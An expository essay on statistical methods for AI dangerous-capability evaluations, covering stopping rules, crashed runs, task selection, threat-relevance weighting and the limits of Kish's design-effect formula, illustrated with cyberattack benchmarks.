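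A statistical model that estimates the whole distribution of task success rates can also use every attempt, provided that it describes that distribution well. The likelihood, which is the probability of the observed results as a function of the success rates, is the same for a given sequence of outcomes whatever rule ended the sequence. A Bayesian analysis combines the likelihood with a prior distribution, so its conclusions don't depend on the rule either. Statisticians call this the Stopping Rule Principle. It doesn't correct the scores in the table, because they are plain averages.

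AISI's tool optstop works this way. It stops sampling once the Bayesian interval for a task or group of tasks is narrow enough or has stopped shrinking (Pilditch, 2026, *Knowing When to Stop*). In nine test settings with about 200 items and ten planned attempts at each, it would have reduced the number of attempts by 57% to 97%. The scores changed by 0.6 percentage points on average, far less than the biases in the table. One reason is that optstop decides when to stop from the interval's width, not simply from whether an attempt has succeeded.

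But the evidence is weaker for a suite of ten pass/fail tasks. In two of the three pass/fail settings, Pilditch could not confirm that the stopped and full scores agreed to within two points, although the nine settings together showed no bias. In a separate simulation, the model's 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. The Stopping Rule Principle also doesn't strictly apply to optstop's decisions about single tasks, because the prior for those decisions depends on the data. Pilditch argues that the prior's influence has nearly vanished by the time a task stops. Optstop also needs the tasks in random order. If a suite runs from easy to hard and optstop ends it early, the hard tasks are never run. Inspect can shuffle the tasks, but does not do so by default.

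### When nothing succeeds

Many safety evaluations end without a single success, and stopping rules are then easier to handle. The probability of the record for task i is the product of the probabilities of its outcomes, multiplied by the probabilities of the decisions to continue or stop. If those decisions depend only on outcomes already in the record, they contain no information about p_i beyond what the outcomes contain. With n_i failures at each task and no success anywhere, the likelihood is therefore

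Π (1 − p_i)^n_i

whatever the stopping rule. An upper bound depends on the rule only through the number of attempts that the rule allowed.

That number can differ a lot. If the model fails every attempt in a ten-task suite, the rule that stops at the first success never takes effect, and the evaluator records 100 failures. The rule that gives up after three failures leaves only 30. If all tasks had the same success rate, the 95% upper bound on it would be 3.0% under the first rule and 9.5% under the second. Stopping on failure therefore leaves the least evidence when an evaluator wants to show that a capability is absent, while stopping on success cuts attempts short only when the model succeeds.

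AISI's *Optimal stopping*, which introduces optstop to evaluators, says stopping is most dangerous when a model rarely succeeds, because "a single rare success can be the whole point of the test". When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target, so a target of 5 points is effectively 1 point. None of the nine main tests triggered this safeguard, because their lowest success rate was about 5%, and Pilditch tested it separately.

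The argument about the likelihood fails if the decision to stop depends on information that is not in the record. For example, an evaluator might read the transcripts and stop a task because the model seems close to succeeding, or far from it. The number of attempts is then informative in a way that no formula based on the recorded outcomes can correct for. Crashes can have the same effect, even though nobody chooses them.

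### Crashed runs

When a run crashes, we don't know how it would have ended. Dropping it is harmless if the chance of crashing is unrelated to the outcome, but there are several reasons to doubt that in agent evaluations.

Longer runs are more likely to hit a network failure or run out of memory. If a run has a 5% chance of crashing in each hour, an eight-hour run crashes 34% of the time. Hard tasks often need longer runs and more complicated environments. Runs close to success may also put unusual strain on the test environment. For example, a working exploit may take down the simulated server that should have recorded it.

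Suppose a task has a true success rate of 30%, and each run has a 5% chance of crashing per hour. In one version of the task, runs that would succeed take eight hours, and runs that would fail stop after one. In the other version, runs that would succeed take one hour, and runs that would fail continue for eight without making progress. The table shows the results an evaluator would get from a large number of attempts.

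| Treatment of crashed runs | Successful runs take longer | Failed runs take longer |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 23% | 38% |
| Count them as failures | 20% | 29% |
| Rerun until every run finishes | 23% | 38% |
| Score them both ways | 20% to 34% | 29% to 54% |

Rerunning crashed runs gives the same answer as dropping them. Each rerun is a new attempt subject to the same crashes, so the finished runs are selected in the same way. Rerunning restores the planned number of attempts and the planned precision, but it doesn't recover the results lost to crashes. Only scoring every crashed run first as a failure and then as a success gives a range that contains the true value in both columns. The range is wide when many runs crash, because it assumes nothing about how they would have ended.

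An evaluator who is willing to make an assumption can narrow it. Let v be the success rate among finished runs. Then

p/(1 − p) = v/(1 − v) × (chance that a failing run finishes) / (chance that a succeeding run finishes)

If successful and failed runs are equally likely to finish, v is the right answer. If successful runs are half as likely to finish as failed ones, the true odds of success are twice the observed odds.

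Suppose that 12 of the 60 planned attempts in the ten-task example crash and none of the 60 succeeds. Assume again that all tasks have the same success rate. Counting the crashes as failures gives a 95% upper bound of 4.9%, while the 48 valid runs alone give about 6%. The first bound is lower because it counts as failures 12 runs in which nobody saw the model fail. It bounds the chance that a run both avoids an infrastructure crash and succeeds, rather than the success rate on valid runs. Dividing it by 0.8, the share of runs that didn't crash, gives back about 6%.

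The 6% upper bound still assumes that crashes are unrelated to whether a run would have succeeded. If succeeding runs were half as likely to finish as failing ones, the bound would be about 11%. If all 12 crashed runs would have succeeded, the full result would be 12 successes in 60 attempts, and the bound would be about 30%. Few people would believe that extreme case, but it shows that a 20% crash rate can affect the conclusion more than sampling error does.

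A crash should count as a failure when it is part of what the evaluator wants to measure. An agent that deletes its own working directory, or exhausts a token budget that is part of the task definition, has failed under the task's conditions. An outage of the evaluator's server is not the agent's failure, and a real attacker would simply start again. Even token budgets need care, because AISI reports that fixed budgets can systematically underestimate what frontier agents can do, especially newer ones.

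Crash rates can also differ between tasks even when crashes don't depend on the outcome of any particular run. Suppose that in the population with success rates of 0.5 and 0.1, 10% of runs crash at the easier tasks and 50% at the harder ones, at random within each task. The pooled rate of the finished runs then tends to 36%, because the harder tasks lose more of their weight. The equal-task average stays at 30% as long as every task keeps at least one valid attempt, and counting crashes as failures gives 25%. Rerunning helps here, because it restores the planned number of attempts at each task and returns the pooled rate to 30%. Comparing crash rates across tasks is therefore useful, but equal rates would not show that crashes are harmless within a task.

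### What evaluation software does with missing runs

Software settings often determine which of these treatments is used before anyone has considered the choice. By default, Inspect stops the whole evaluation at the first error. If the evaluator lets it continue, it leaves failed runs unscored, according to AISI's *Handling Errors*. Another option scores failed runs on the state they had reached. AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four runs: one correct, one incorrect, one with an error and one whose grader gave an unreadable verdict. The unreadable verdict is excluded from the accuracy in both of the following cases. The accuracy is 1/2 if Inspect also leaves out the error, and 1/3 if the error came from the agent's run and Inspect scores the unfinished work as incorrect.

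Inspect treats failures by the tested model differently from failures in grading. When the model's answer doesn't follow the required format, the built-in scorers that extract answers count it as incorrect. When a grading model produces an unreadable verdict, Inspect leaves the run unscored. This rule is sensible, but the summary can omit how many attempts are missing. With the default settings, a task with one correct attempt and one unscored attempt gets a score of 100%. Inspect counts it as one scored task and no unscored tasks, so the totals don't show that n_i fell from two to one, although the log still contains the individual attempts.

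AISI warns that if a bug affects only certain inputs, automatic retries will "re-roll" those inputs more often and may raise their chance of success. It advises checking afterwards whether runs with retries have significantly different results from the others. The same documentation describes agent runs that hang, and hang again after someone kills and restarts the process. Evaluators can tell Inspect to record these runs as errors and close the evaluation. This ends the loop, but the runs it removes are unlikely to be a random sample.

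Excluding runs by hand can introduce a similar bias. Suppose a model succeeds in 18 of 60 attempts, and the evaluator checks the 42 failures for infrastructure faults, finds faults in six and drops those runs. The success rate rises from 30% to 33%. Some of the 18 successful runs probably had faults too, but the evaluator didn't check them. The evaluator should fix the criteria for excluding runs beforehand and apply them to successes and failures alike.

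An experiment from November 2026 shows how much the treatment of missing answers can matter. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave the open model gpt-oss-20b chains of 48 or 96 arithmetic steps and compared how often it got the first 48 steps right. In the longer version, 69 of 800 runs gave no readable answer, and 21 of these had hit the token limit. No other version had more than 17 runs without a readable answer, so whether an answer was missing depended on the length of the task.

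Zhao had decided in advance to count these runs as failures, and on that basis the model scored 31.5 percentage points lower on the longer version. Dropping unreadable runs everywhere reduced the difference to 27.0 points, and scoring all 69 as correct left at least 22.8. The main conclusion held under all three treatments. A smaller comparison, which isolated the effect of asking for more steps (along with a small change in the instructions), was less secure. The difference fell from 11.4 points to 8.2 when Zhao dropped the unreadable runs, and to as little as 2.7 in the worst case. Most of the 11.4-point difference could therefore have come from runs in which the model gave no usable answer.

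### Tasks that enter an analysis because of their runs

An analysis of a model's consistency needs at least two valid runs per task, so it excludes tasks with fewer. Some evaluators also remove tasks that the model never solves, because those tasks may be broken. In the population with success rates of 0.5 and 0.1, making six attempts per task and keeping only tasks with at least one success would raise the equal-task average from 30% to 41%.

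Zhao studied this kind of selection for a different quantity. In Zhao's model, every task has a hidden difficulty and a length, which is the time a human needs for it. A number k describes how an agent's risk of failure accumulates with length. If 1/k equals 1, the risk per minute is constant. A value of 1/k above 1 would mean, under further assumptions, that the risk per minute falls as a task goes on. Zhao estimates 1/k by comparing how often one run succeeds with how often two runs at the same task both succeed.

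Selecting tasks by their number of runs does not change 1/k if a task's chance of entering the analysis is the product of two factors, one that depends only on its length and one that depends only on its difficulty. For example, long tasks may be half as likely to enter as short ones, and difficult tasks a third as likely as easy ones, as long as the ratio for difficulty is the same at every length. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. It fails if evaluators repeat runs mainly on tasks that are both long and difficult.

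Zhao calculated the error in toy cases where the true value is 1. When a task's chance of being included equals its failure rate, the estimate tends to 1.14. When it equals the success rate, the estimate tends to 1.73, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that the risk falls during a task when it is constant. Removing the tasks that all or none of the other models solve gives 1.69. These errors are all upward, but that need not be true in general.

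Zhao's condition prevents bias in 1/k but not in the average success rate. If difficult tasks are less likely to be selected at every length, 1/k stays the same but the average success rate of the selected tasks is too high. Selection leaves an equal-task average unbiased only if it is unrelated to the model's chance of success. Neither condition can be checked from the outcomes alone. Zhao applied the method to public data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, and left out runs flagged with fatal errors. The analysis had to assume that neither these exclusions nor METR's decisions about which runs to repeat carried information about the outcomes. Including the flagged runs in one version of the analysis changed the results little, which is reassuring about those runs but can't test the assumption about repeats.

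### What a report should record

An evaluation report should state the stopping rule and the maximum number of attempts, and whether the evaluator fixed both before the first run. For each task, it should give the numbers of planned, started and valid attempts and the number of successes. It should also list the outcomes in order, so that a reader can calculate an unbiased average from the first attempts, or from all those that the plan guaranteed. Inspect's log lists every attempt that early stopping skipped, but the field for the reason is optional, so evaluators need to fill it in.

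For each crashed run, the report should give the cause, the time and tokens used, and how far the model had got. Readers can then see whether crashes were concentrated in long runs or in runs that had already completed most of the task. The report should also say how many reruns each task had, who decided that a run was invalid, and whether that person knew the outcome. It should include tasks that ended with no valid attempts, listed with a count of zero.

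A report should give the score with upper bounds under different assumptions about the crashes. In the ten-task example, the entry might read: "None of the 48 valid attempts succeeded, and 12 other runs crashed. The 95% upper bound on a common success rate is about 6% if crashes are unrelated to outcomes, about 11% if runs that would succeed are half as likely to finish as runs that would fail, and about 30% if every crashed run would have succeeded."

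## What does it cost to weight tasks by threat relevance?

An equal-task average reflects the mix of tasks in the suite, which may differ from the mix of steps in a real attack. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) observed that evaluators concentrate on exploiting software flaws and often overlook reconnaissance, evading detection and keeping access to a system after breaking in.

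Suppose eight tasks in the ten-task example test exploitation and two test evading detection. The equal-task average gives evasion 20% of the weight. If the attack in question depends equally on both skills, the evaluator may want evasion to count for half, which gives the example's weights of 0.25 for each evasion task and 0.0625 for each exploitation task. If every task still has six attempts, any loss of precision comes from the weights alone.

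### Correcting a sample or choosing the question

Survey statisticians mostly use weights to correct a sample. Kalton and colleagues describe a country with 80% of its people in one region and 20% in the other, where a survey interviews 1,000 households in each. This over-represents people in the smaller region, so the estimate of the national average needs weights to correct for it. The true national average doesn't depend on the weights, and the statistician can calculate the right weights from the two regions' populations. The unequal weights reduce the effective sample size from 2,000 interviews to 1,471.

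AI evaluators need weights of this kind when they draw tasks unevenly from a known pool, for example 50 web tasks and 50 cryptography tasks from a pool that is mostly web tasks. METR gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks for a related reason.

Unlike correction weights, threat-relevance weights define the quantity being estimated. If evasion counts for half, that is because the evaluator chose that share, not because evasion makes up half of some pool of tasks, and the results can't show whether the choice was right. An evaluator who ignores threat weights gets a valid estimate of a different quantity, rather than the biased estimate of a known quantity that comes from ignoring correction weights.

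The precision lost to threat weights is not a reason to avoid them if they reflect what the evaluator wants to know. The loss is larger when the suite's mix of tasks is a poorer match for that question. A suite of five evasion tasks and five exploitation tasks would give each skill half of the score without any weights, and all ten tasks would count fully.

### Deriving the Kish weighting effect

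Write r_i for the observed success rate at task i. The weighted score is ΣW_i r_i. If the results at different tasks are independent, its variance is the sum of the variances of the terms, and multiplying r_i by W_i multiplies its variance by W_i². If every r_i has the same variance, v, then

variance of the weighted score = v × ΣW_i²

With equal weights, each W_i is 1/K and the sum of squares is K × 1/K² = 1/K, so the variance is v/K. The ratio of the two variances is

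KΣW_i²

This equals 1 + CV². The weights sum to 1, so their mean is 1/K. Their variance is the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean, or ΣW_i²/K − 1/K². Dividing the variance by the squared mean, 1/K², gives CV² = KΣW_i² − 1. The standard deviation again has K as its divisor. If the weights don't sum to 1, the factor is KΣw_i²/(Σw_i)².

In the ten-task example, the squared weights sum to 2 × 0.25² + 8 × 0.0625² = 0.15625. Multiplying by the number of tasks gives a Kish weighting effect of 1.5625. The standard error grows by a factor of the square root of 1.5625, which is an increase of 25%. For a claim about the population of tasks, with ρ at 0.5 and an average success rate of one half, the standard error rises from 12.1 to 15.1 percentage points.

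Dividing K by the weighting effect gives the effective number of tasks, 1/ΣW_i², which is the number of equally weighted tasks that would give the same variance. Here it is 6.4, so the weights reduce precision as much as removing 3.6 of ten equally weighted tasks would.

A single heavy task can increase the variance much more. Suppose that one of 50 tasks has half of the weight and the other 49 share the rest equally. The sum of squared weights is 0.25 + 0.25/49 = 0.255, which leaves only 3.9 effective tasks. The variance is 12.8 times as large as with equal weights. Adding more light tasks barely helps, because the effective number of tasks can never exceed 1/W², where W is the largest weight. With a largest weight of one half, that limit is 4, even with a thousand tasks. Building more tasks for the heavy part of the threat helps more. If five tasks shared the first half of the weight equally,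 and the same 49 shared the other half, the effective number would be 18.

The range of the weights also limits the cost. If the largest weight is R times the smallest, the weighting effect cannot exceed

(R + 1)² / (4R)

however many tasks there are. This is 1.13 for weights that differ by a factor of 2, 1.56 for a factor of 4, 3.03 for a factor of 10 and 5.51 for a factor of 20. Kalton and colleagues print the same four values for a population that divides evenly into two groups. The ten-task example is the worst case for a factor of 4, because the heavy and light tasks each have half of the total weight.

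The derivation assumes that every observed success rate has the same variance, which can fail when some tasks have success rates near 0% or 100%. Zipf and Valliant (2026) call the assumptions behind Kish's formula "extremely restrictive" in *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*.

### Severity weights are cheap

Benchmarks that weight by severity usually have a scale with three or four levels, so they lose little precision. In *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) test whether models write secure code, using 98 cases based on real vulnerabilities at the Chinese company Alibaba. They give a weight of 4 to each of 34 critical cases, 2 to each of 49 high-severity cases and 1 to each of 15 medium ones. The weights sum to 249 and their squares to 755, so the weighting effect is 98 × 755/249² = 1.19. The 98 weighted cases give about the same precision as 82 equally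 weighted ones, and the standard error is 9% larger than it would be with equal weights.

Chen and colleagues test each case in four scenarios, and scenarios without security hints get four times the weight of those with hints. The four scenarios are built around the same vulnerability and so are not independent, which makes the case a better unit for this calculation than the scenario. Every case has the same scenario weights, so the relative weights of the cases remain 4, 2 and 1, and the effective number remains 82. Treating the 392 combinations of case and scenario as separate tasks would give a weighting effect of 1.62 and an effective number of 242.

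Mild weights also tend to change the score very little. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) uses weights of 3, 2 and 1 for life-safety, compliance and general items. Its 150 items have a total weight of 386, which puts the weighting effect between 1.04 and 1.10. On average, the weights raised the error rate by about 4% in relative terms. The relative increase could not have exceeded 17%, because the largest weight is 1.17 times the mean.

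The same limit applies to any weighted score. In the ten-task example, the largest weight is 2.5 times the mean, so the weighted score can be up to 2.5 times the equal-task average. A model that always succeeded at the two evasion tasks and always failed at the rest would have a weighted score of 50%, compared with an equal-task average of 20%. Strong weights can therefore change the conclusion, but they also reduce precision the most.

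### Money weights are expensive

Dollar values span a wider range. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) collected 40 real vulnerabilities for which organisations had paid rewards, known as bug bounties. The rewards for reporting a vulnerability ranged from $40 to $30,485. Three agents each found vulnerabilities in two of the 40 tasks (5%), but their finds were worth $1,025, $1,350 and $2,400. Because each agent succeeded only twice, its dollar total depends heavily on which two tasks it happened to solve.

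The imbalance is more extreme for smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contains 541 past attacks on such contracts. The attacker's profit is verified for 539 of them, with a median of $49,000, a maximum of $513 million and a total of $1.1 billion. If an evaluator weighted these cases by profit, the largest would get nearly half the weight. The 539 cases would count as no more than about five, and the variance would be over 100 times as large as with equal weights.

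Huang and colleagues avoid this in their main exploitation score, which averages the share of the original attacker's profit that the agent obtained, weighting each case equally. They also report total profit over the 200 cases they used, which can rank models differently. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 obtained nearly the same average share, 0.44 and 0.43, but their total profits were $57.4 million and $25.3 million. GLM-5.1 obtained an average share of only 0.25 but made $35.0 million, more than GPT-5.4. A few large cases could explain that reversal.

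Xiao, Killian and colleagues argue for scoring in dollars on SCONE-bench, a benchmark of 405 smart contracts that attackers had exploited, because attackers care about money rather than the number of flaws they find. They acknowledge that a few outliers dominate the total. Among 19 flaws that AI agents exploited in contracts attacked after the models' training data ended, two accounted for 92% of the value. Weighting by value gives the 19 flaws an effective sample size of less than two.

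These dollar values reflect both a task's weight and how well the agent performed on it. On one contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus attacked more of the places where the same flaw occurred. A pass/fail score would not show that difference in ability. An evaluator can separate weight from performance by fixing each task's weight in advance and scoring the share of the available money that the agent takes.

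Xiao and colleagues also found almost no correlation between a contract's complexity and the money an attack yielded, which seemed to depend mainly on how much the contract held. This weakens the case for weighting tasks by money when measuring capability. If a model's chance of success is unrelated to a task's monetary value, the weighted and equal-task averages have the same expected value, and the weights only add noise. Money weights are more useful for estimating how much an attacker could have stolen from a particular set of contracts.

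A price is also an imperfect measure of harm. A bug bounty is what an organisation paid for a report, and that amount may differ greatly from the damage an attack would have caused. Zhang and colleagues assign no dollar value to their exploitation tasks, partly because the harm from an attack is harder to quantify.

### Where threat weights could come from

Public evaluations that weight each task by its contribution to a specified harm are hard to find. Rodriguez and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, come close. They analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, selected seven typical kinds of attack and looked for the stages that take attackers the most effort. Their benchmark includes weights for attack techniques, based on how common each is in practice. However, their main result for an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash is a plain count of challenges solved,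 11 of 50.

Threat relevance depends only partly on how often attackers use a technique. They may use one often because it is already easy, in which case an AI model that can do it adds little. If a technique is rare because few people have the skill for it, a model that supplies the skill could matter a great deal.

A risk model could take this into account. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine such models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The chance of success is broken into steps, and experts estimate how each part of the risk model would change if attackers had an AI model able to solve a given benchmark task. An evaluator could turn these estimates into task weights by asking how much the expected harm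 would rise if the AI model improved slightly at each step. Murray and colleagues instead measure an AI model's capability by the hardest task it can solve.

How much weight a task should get depends on how capable the model already is. In these risk models, an attack succeeds only if every step succeeds. Suppose an attack has two independent steps with success rates of 90% and 10%, so it works 9% of the time. Raising the first rate by ten percentage points raises the attack's success rate to 10%, while raising the second by the same amount doubles it to 18%. The harder step should therefore get far more weight, but only until the model can do it reliably. Fixed weights can describe small changes around one level of capability, but they become outdated as models improve.

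A weighted average can also hide a bottleneck. The two steps above have an average success rate of 50%, but the whole attack rarely works. If the threat requires every step, the evaluator should also report the success rate for each step or test the whole attack.

Weights cannot make up for steps that have no tasks, either. Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, and neither tests social engineering (tricking people into giving access), though several of their scenarios involve it. An evaluator who gives that step zero weight because no task exists for it makes a strong assumption about the threat.

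Some published benchmarks weight by difficulty rather than importance. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on computer infrastructure, gives each check within a task a weight of 1.1 minus the share of recorded attempts that passed it. An agent that passes seven of eight checks but misses the hardest can score 53%, compared with 88% with equal weights. This helps to separate strong agents from weak ones, but the weights depend on which agents the evaluators tested. A dangerous step that most models pass easily would get almost no weight.

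### Doubt about the weights

The Kish weighting effect measures the extra variance from a particular set of weights but does not include uncertainty about whether those weights are right. For example, if a suite has two tasks and one expert puts all the weight on task A while another puts it all on task B, their average weight is one half for each task. The weighting effect is then 1, its lowest possible value, even though the experts disagree completely.

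Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the effects of AI on one type of ransomware attack, in two rounds with a discussion in between. The experts disagreed a lot, much more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about probabilities, and more as the benchmark tasks got harder. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Weights derived from such estimates would probably be least certain for the hardest tasks, which may be the ones that matter most.

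The simplest way to show doubt about the weights is to calculate the score under several sets of them. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a benchmark for the governance of robots and other embodied agents, acknowledges that its 22 weights have not been calibrated empirically. It recommends comparing systems under at least three sets of weights and pointing out any changes in ranking.

Suppose the model in the ten-task example succeeds in one of six attempts at one evasion task and two of six at the other. It succeeds in every attempt at four exploitation tasks and in half of its attempts at the other four. Its average success rate is 25% for evasion and 75% for exploitation. The table shows how the score and the cost of weighting depend on evasion's share of the weight.

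| Weight on evasion | Score | Kish weighting effect | Effective number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (equal weights) | 65% | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| 30% | 60% | 1.06 | 9.4 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.56 | 6.4 |
| 70% | 40% | 2.56 | 3.9 |

If experts think evasion should have between 30% and 70% of the weight, the score ranges from 40% to 60%. This range is separate from the standard error, which would shrink with more tasks and attempts. Only a better understanding of the threat would narrow the range. The evaluator might write: "The score is 50%, with a standard error of about 15 points. Under other plausible weights, it would be between 40% and 60%."

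When each task has its own plausible range of weights, the evaluator can find the highest possible score in three steps:

1. Give every task its lowest plausible weight.
2. Add weight to the task with the highest observed success rate until it reaches its upper limit.
3. Continue with the next-highest task until the weights sum to 1.

Starting from the task with the lowest success rate gives the lowest possible score. If every weight in the example could be anywhere from half to twice its central value, the score could range from 35% to 69%. This range is wide because it allows the errors in all the weights to push the score in the same direction. If several experts each supplied a full set of weights, calculating one score per expert gives a more realistic range.

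The evaluator should fix the weights before seeing any results, since it is otherwise easy to choose weights that give a convenient answer. Publishing the equal-task average next to the weighted score also helps. Chen and colleagues publish both, as does *SQBench* (2026), a benchmark of workplace tasks with weights fixed in advance. If the two scores are close, readers don't need to decide which weights are right. Readers can see the reason for any large difference in the success rates for each type of task.

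### Trimming extreme weights

Survey statisticians sometimes trim, or cap, very large weights. Kalton and colleagues suggest trimming when adjustments for people who didn't respond cause a substantial loss of precision. Trimming introduces some bias, but it can reduce the variance enough to more than offset it.

Trimming threat weights involves the same arithmetic, but it changes what the score measures. In the 50-task suite where one task has half the weight, capping that task at 10% and spreading the rest equally would raise the effective number of tasks from 3.9 to 38. The new score would be far more precise, but it would describe a threat in which that task accounts for 10% of the importance instead of half, which is the wrong threat if the evaluator believes the original weights.

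That trade is good if the heavy and light tasks have similar enough success rates. If the evaluator in the ten-task example caps the weight of each evasion task at 0.15, the total weight on evasion falls from 50% to 30%, and the standard error for a population claim falls from 15.1 to 12.4 points. The expected score shifts by 20% of the difference between the true average success rates for evasion and exploitation. If we treat the original weights as correct, the capped score has a smaller expected squared error than the original score when that difference is below about 43 points. The equal-task average shifts by 30% of the difference, so it improves on the original score only when the difference is below about 30 points. With four times as many tasks in the same proportions, both limits would halve.

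An evaluator cannot tell from ten tasks which side of these limits they are on. The observed difference in the example is 50 points, but with only two evasion tasks its standard error is about 30 points. If the evaluator chose a cap after seeing the data, they could also reduce the weight of tasks with unwelcome results.

Trimming is easier to defend when the extreme weight is doubtful. If one expert out of nine gives a task half the weight and the others give it about 5%, a cap can be a reasonable judgement about the threat. The evaluator should choose the cap in advance and also report the untrimmed score. When the experts agree that a step is that important, it is better to build more tasks for it. Replacing the two evasion tasks with eight, for a total of 16 tasks, would keep half the weight on evasion and make all 16 count equally.

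## When does the 1 + CV² formula give the wrong answer?

In the ten-task example, the Kish weighting effect is 1.5625 for every model, because 1 + CV² depends only on the weights. The actual effect of weighting on the variance also depends on how the model performs. On pass/fail tasks, weights can raise the variance by much more than the formula gives, and sometimes they lower it.

### What the formula assumes

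The formula assumes that every task's observed success rate has the same variance and that the weights are unrelated to the outcomes. Survey statisticians call such weights "haphazard", and *balance* (2023), a paper on a Python package for survey weighting, uses the term in its definition of Kish's design effect.

The equal-variance assumption is stricter than necessary. Let w_i be a task's weight divided by the average weight, and v_i the variance of its observed success rate. Then

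(variance of the weighted score) / (variance of the equal-task average) = 1 + CV² + cov(w_i², v_i) / (mean v_i)

where cov is the covariance across tasks. The variances may differ, so long as they are uncorrelated with the squared weights. If the heavy tasks have less variable results than the light ones, the last term is negative and 1 + CV² is too high. If they have more variable results, it is too low.

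For a fixed suite, v_i is p_i(1 − p_i)/n_i. The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a success rate of 50%, 0.16 for 20% or 80%, 0.0475 for 5% or 95%, and 0.0099 for 1% or 99%. A task the model completes half the time has about 25 times the variance of one it completes 1% of the time. Weights related to success rates are therefore usually related to variances too. An exception is a suite where the model succeeds at 20% of attempts on the heavy tasks and 80% on the light ones. The variances are then equal, and the weighted score has exactly 1.56 times the variance of the equal-task average.

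Threat weights could easily be related to success rates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that, among the 228 software tasks METR uses, longer tasks are generally harder for AI models, although difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human working time. On such a suite, an evaluator who gave more weight to long operations would be giving more weight to tasks with low success rates.

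### A gain that the formula cannot express

Kalton and colleagues show the problem with the country from the previous section (80% of people in one region, 20% in the other, 1,000 interviews in each), for which the formula gives 1.36. Now suppose that the survey asks a yes/no question, and the share of households answering yes is 5% in the large region and 50% in the small one. The variance of the weighted estimate is

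0.8² × 0.0475/1,000 + 0.2² × 0.25/1,000 = 0.0000404

The national share is 14%, so a simple random sample of 2,000 households would have a variance of 0.14 × 0.86/2,000 = 0.0000602. The true design effect is the actual design's variance divided by this one, which is 0.67, so the 2,000 interviews give about the same precision as a simple random sample of nearly 3,000. The formula cannot give a design effect below 1, because CV² is never negative.

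Most of the gain comes from fixing the number of interviews in each region, which removes the random variation in how many households a sample would draw from each. A survey that split its 2,000 interviews 80/20 would already have a design effect of 0.73. The equal split lowers the variance by a further 8%, because it moves interviews to the region where answers vary more.

With less extreme rates, the formula does well. If the shares are 50% in the large region and 80% in the small one, the variance under the equal split is 1.43 times the variance under the 80/20 split. If the shares are swapped, it is 1.26 times. Both are close to the formula's 1.36, and Kalton and colleagues consider the formula adequate for most planning. Household surveys often measure things that between 20% and 80% of people have or do, whereas suites of dangerous-capability tasks often have many success rates near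 zero.

Weights can also reduce variance when some people don't respond to a survey. Little and Vartivarian (2005), in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, studied surveys that group people and give more weight to groups with low response rates. These weights only add noise, as Kish's formula assumes, if the groups don't differ in their answers. If they do differ, the weights correct for chance imbalances between the groups and usually reduce the variance.

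The formula is also wrong for the equal-task average when five tasks have ten attempts each and five have two. At a ρ of 0.5, the equal-task average is more precise than the pooled rate, but applying the formula to the weights of the 60 attempts gives a design effect of 1.8, which implies that the pooled rate is far more precise.

### The ten-task example with hard and easy tasks

Take the weighted suite again, with two evasion tasks at 0.25 each, eight exploitation tasks at 0.0625 each, and six attempts at every task. For a fixed-suite claim, the variance of the weighted score is

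Σ W_i² p_i(1 − p_i)/6

Suppose the model's success rate is 1% on each evasion task and 30% on each exploitation task. Before we divide by six, the evasion tasks contribute 2 × 0.0625 × 0.0099 = 0.0012 to the sum and the exploitation tasks contribute 8 × 0.0039 × 0.21 = 0.0066, so the standard error is 3.6 percentage points. If the rates are reversed, the expected score is still 15.5%, but the standard error is 6.7 points.

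To get a design effect, we divide each of these variances by the variance of the success rate over 60 independent attempts, each at a task drawn at random with probability W_i. Such attempts would succeed 15.5% of the time in both cases, so the variance is 0.155 × 0.845/60 and the standard error is 4.7 points.

| | Evasion 1%, exploitation 30% | Evasion 30%, exploitation 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the weighted score | 3.6 points | 6.7 points |
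| True design effect | 0.60 | 2.03 |
| 1 + CV² | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| Variance relative to the equal-task average | 0.46 | 5.32 |

As in the survey example, part of the difference from 1.56 does not come from the weights. Making exactly six attempts at every task, instead of a random number, multiplies the variance by 0.84 in both columns. The rest comes from the mismatch between weights and attempts, which multiplies the variance by 0.71 in one case and 2.42 in the other.

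The last row matters most to an evaluator who has calculated a standard error for the equal-task average and wants to adjust it for the weights. Multiplying that standard error by the square root of 1.56 would give 6.7 points in the first case, where the right answer is 3.6, and 3.6 points in the second, where the right answer is 6.7. The second error is more dangerous because the reported interval would be little more than half as wide as it should be. For any set of weights, the ratio in the last row can be as high as (largest weight / average weight)², which is 6.25 here.

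Claims about the population of tasks have the same problem. If ρ is the same for evasion and exploitation tasks, each group's variance is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its average success rate, and the ratios in the last row don't change.

### When the most threat-relevant tasks are the hardest

A threat assessment is more likely to match the first column of the table. A step that blocks most attackers may deserve a heavy weight for that reason, and current models may rarely complete it. The formula then overstates the standard error, and an evaluator might welcome the correction from 1.56 to 0.60.

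But a small standard error in percentage points is a poor guide to the part of the threat that matters. In the first column, evasion has half the weight but contributes only 0.5 points to the score of 15.5%. If the model's success rate on evasion rose from 1% to 3%, the score would rise by one point, well within the standard error, although the model would be three times as likely to succeed at the step that had been holding attackers back.

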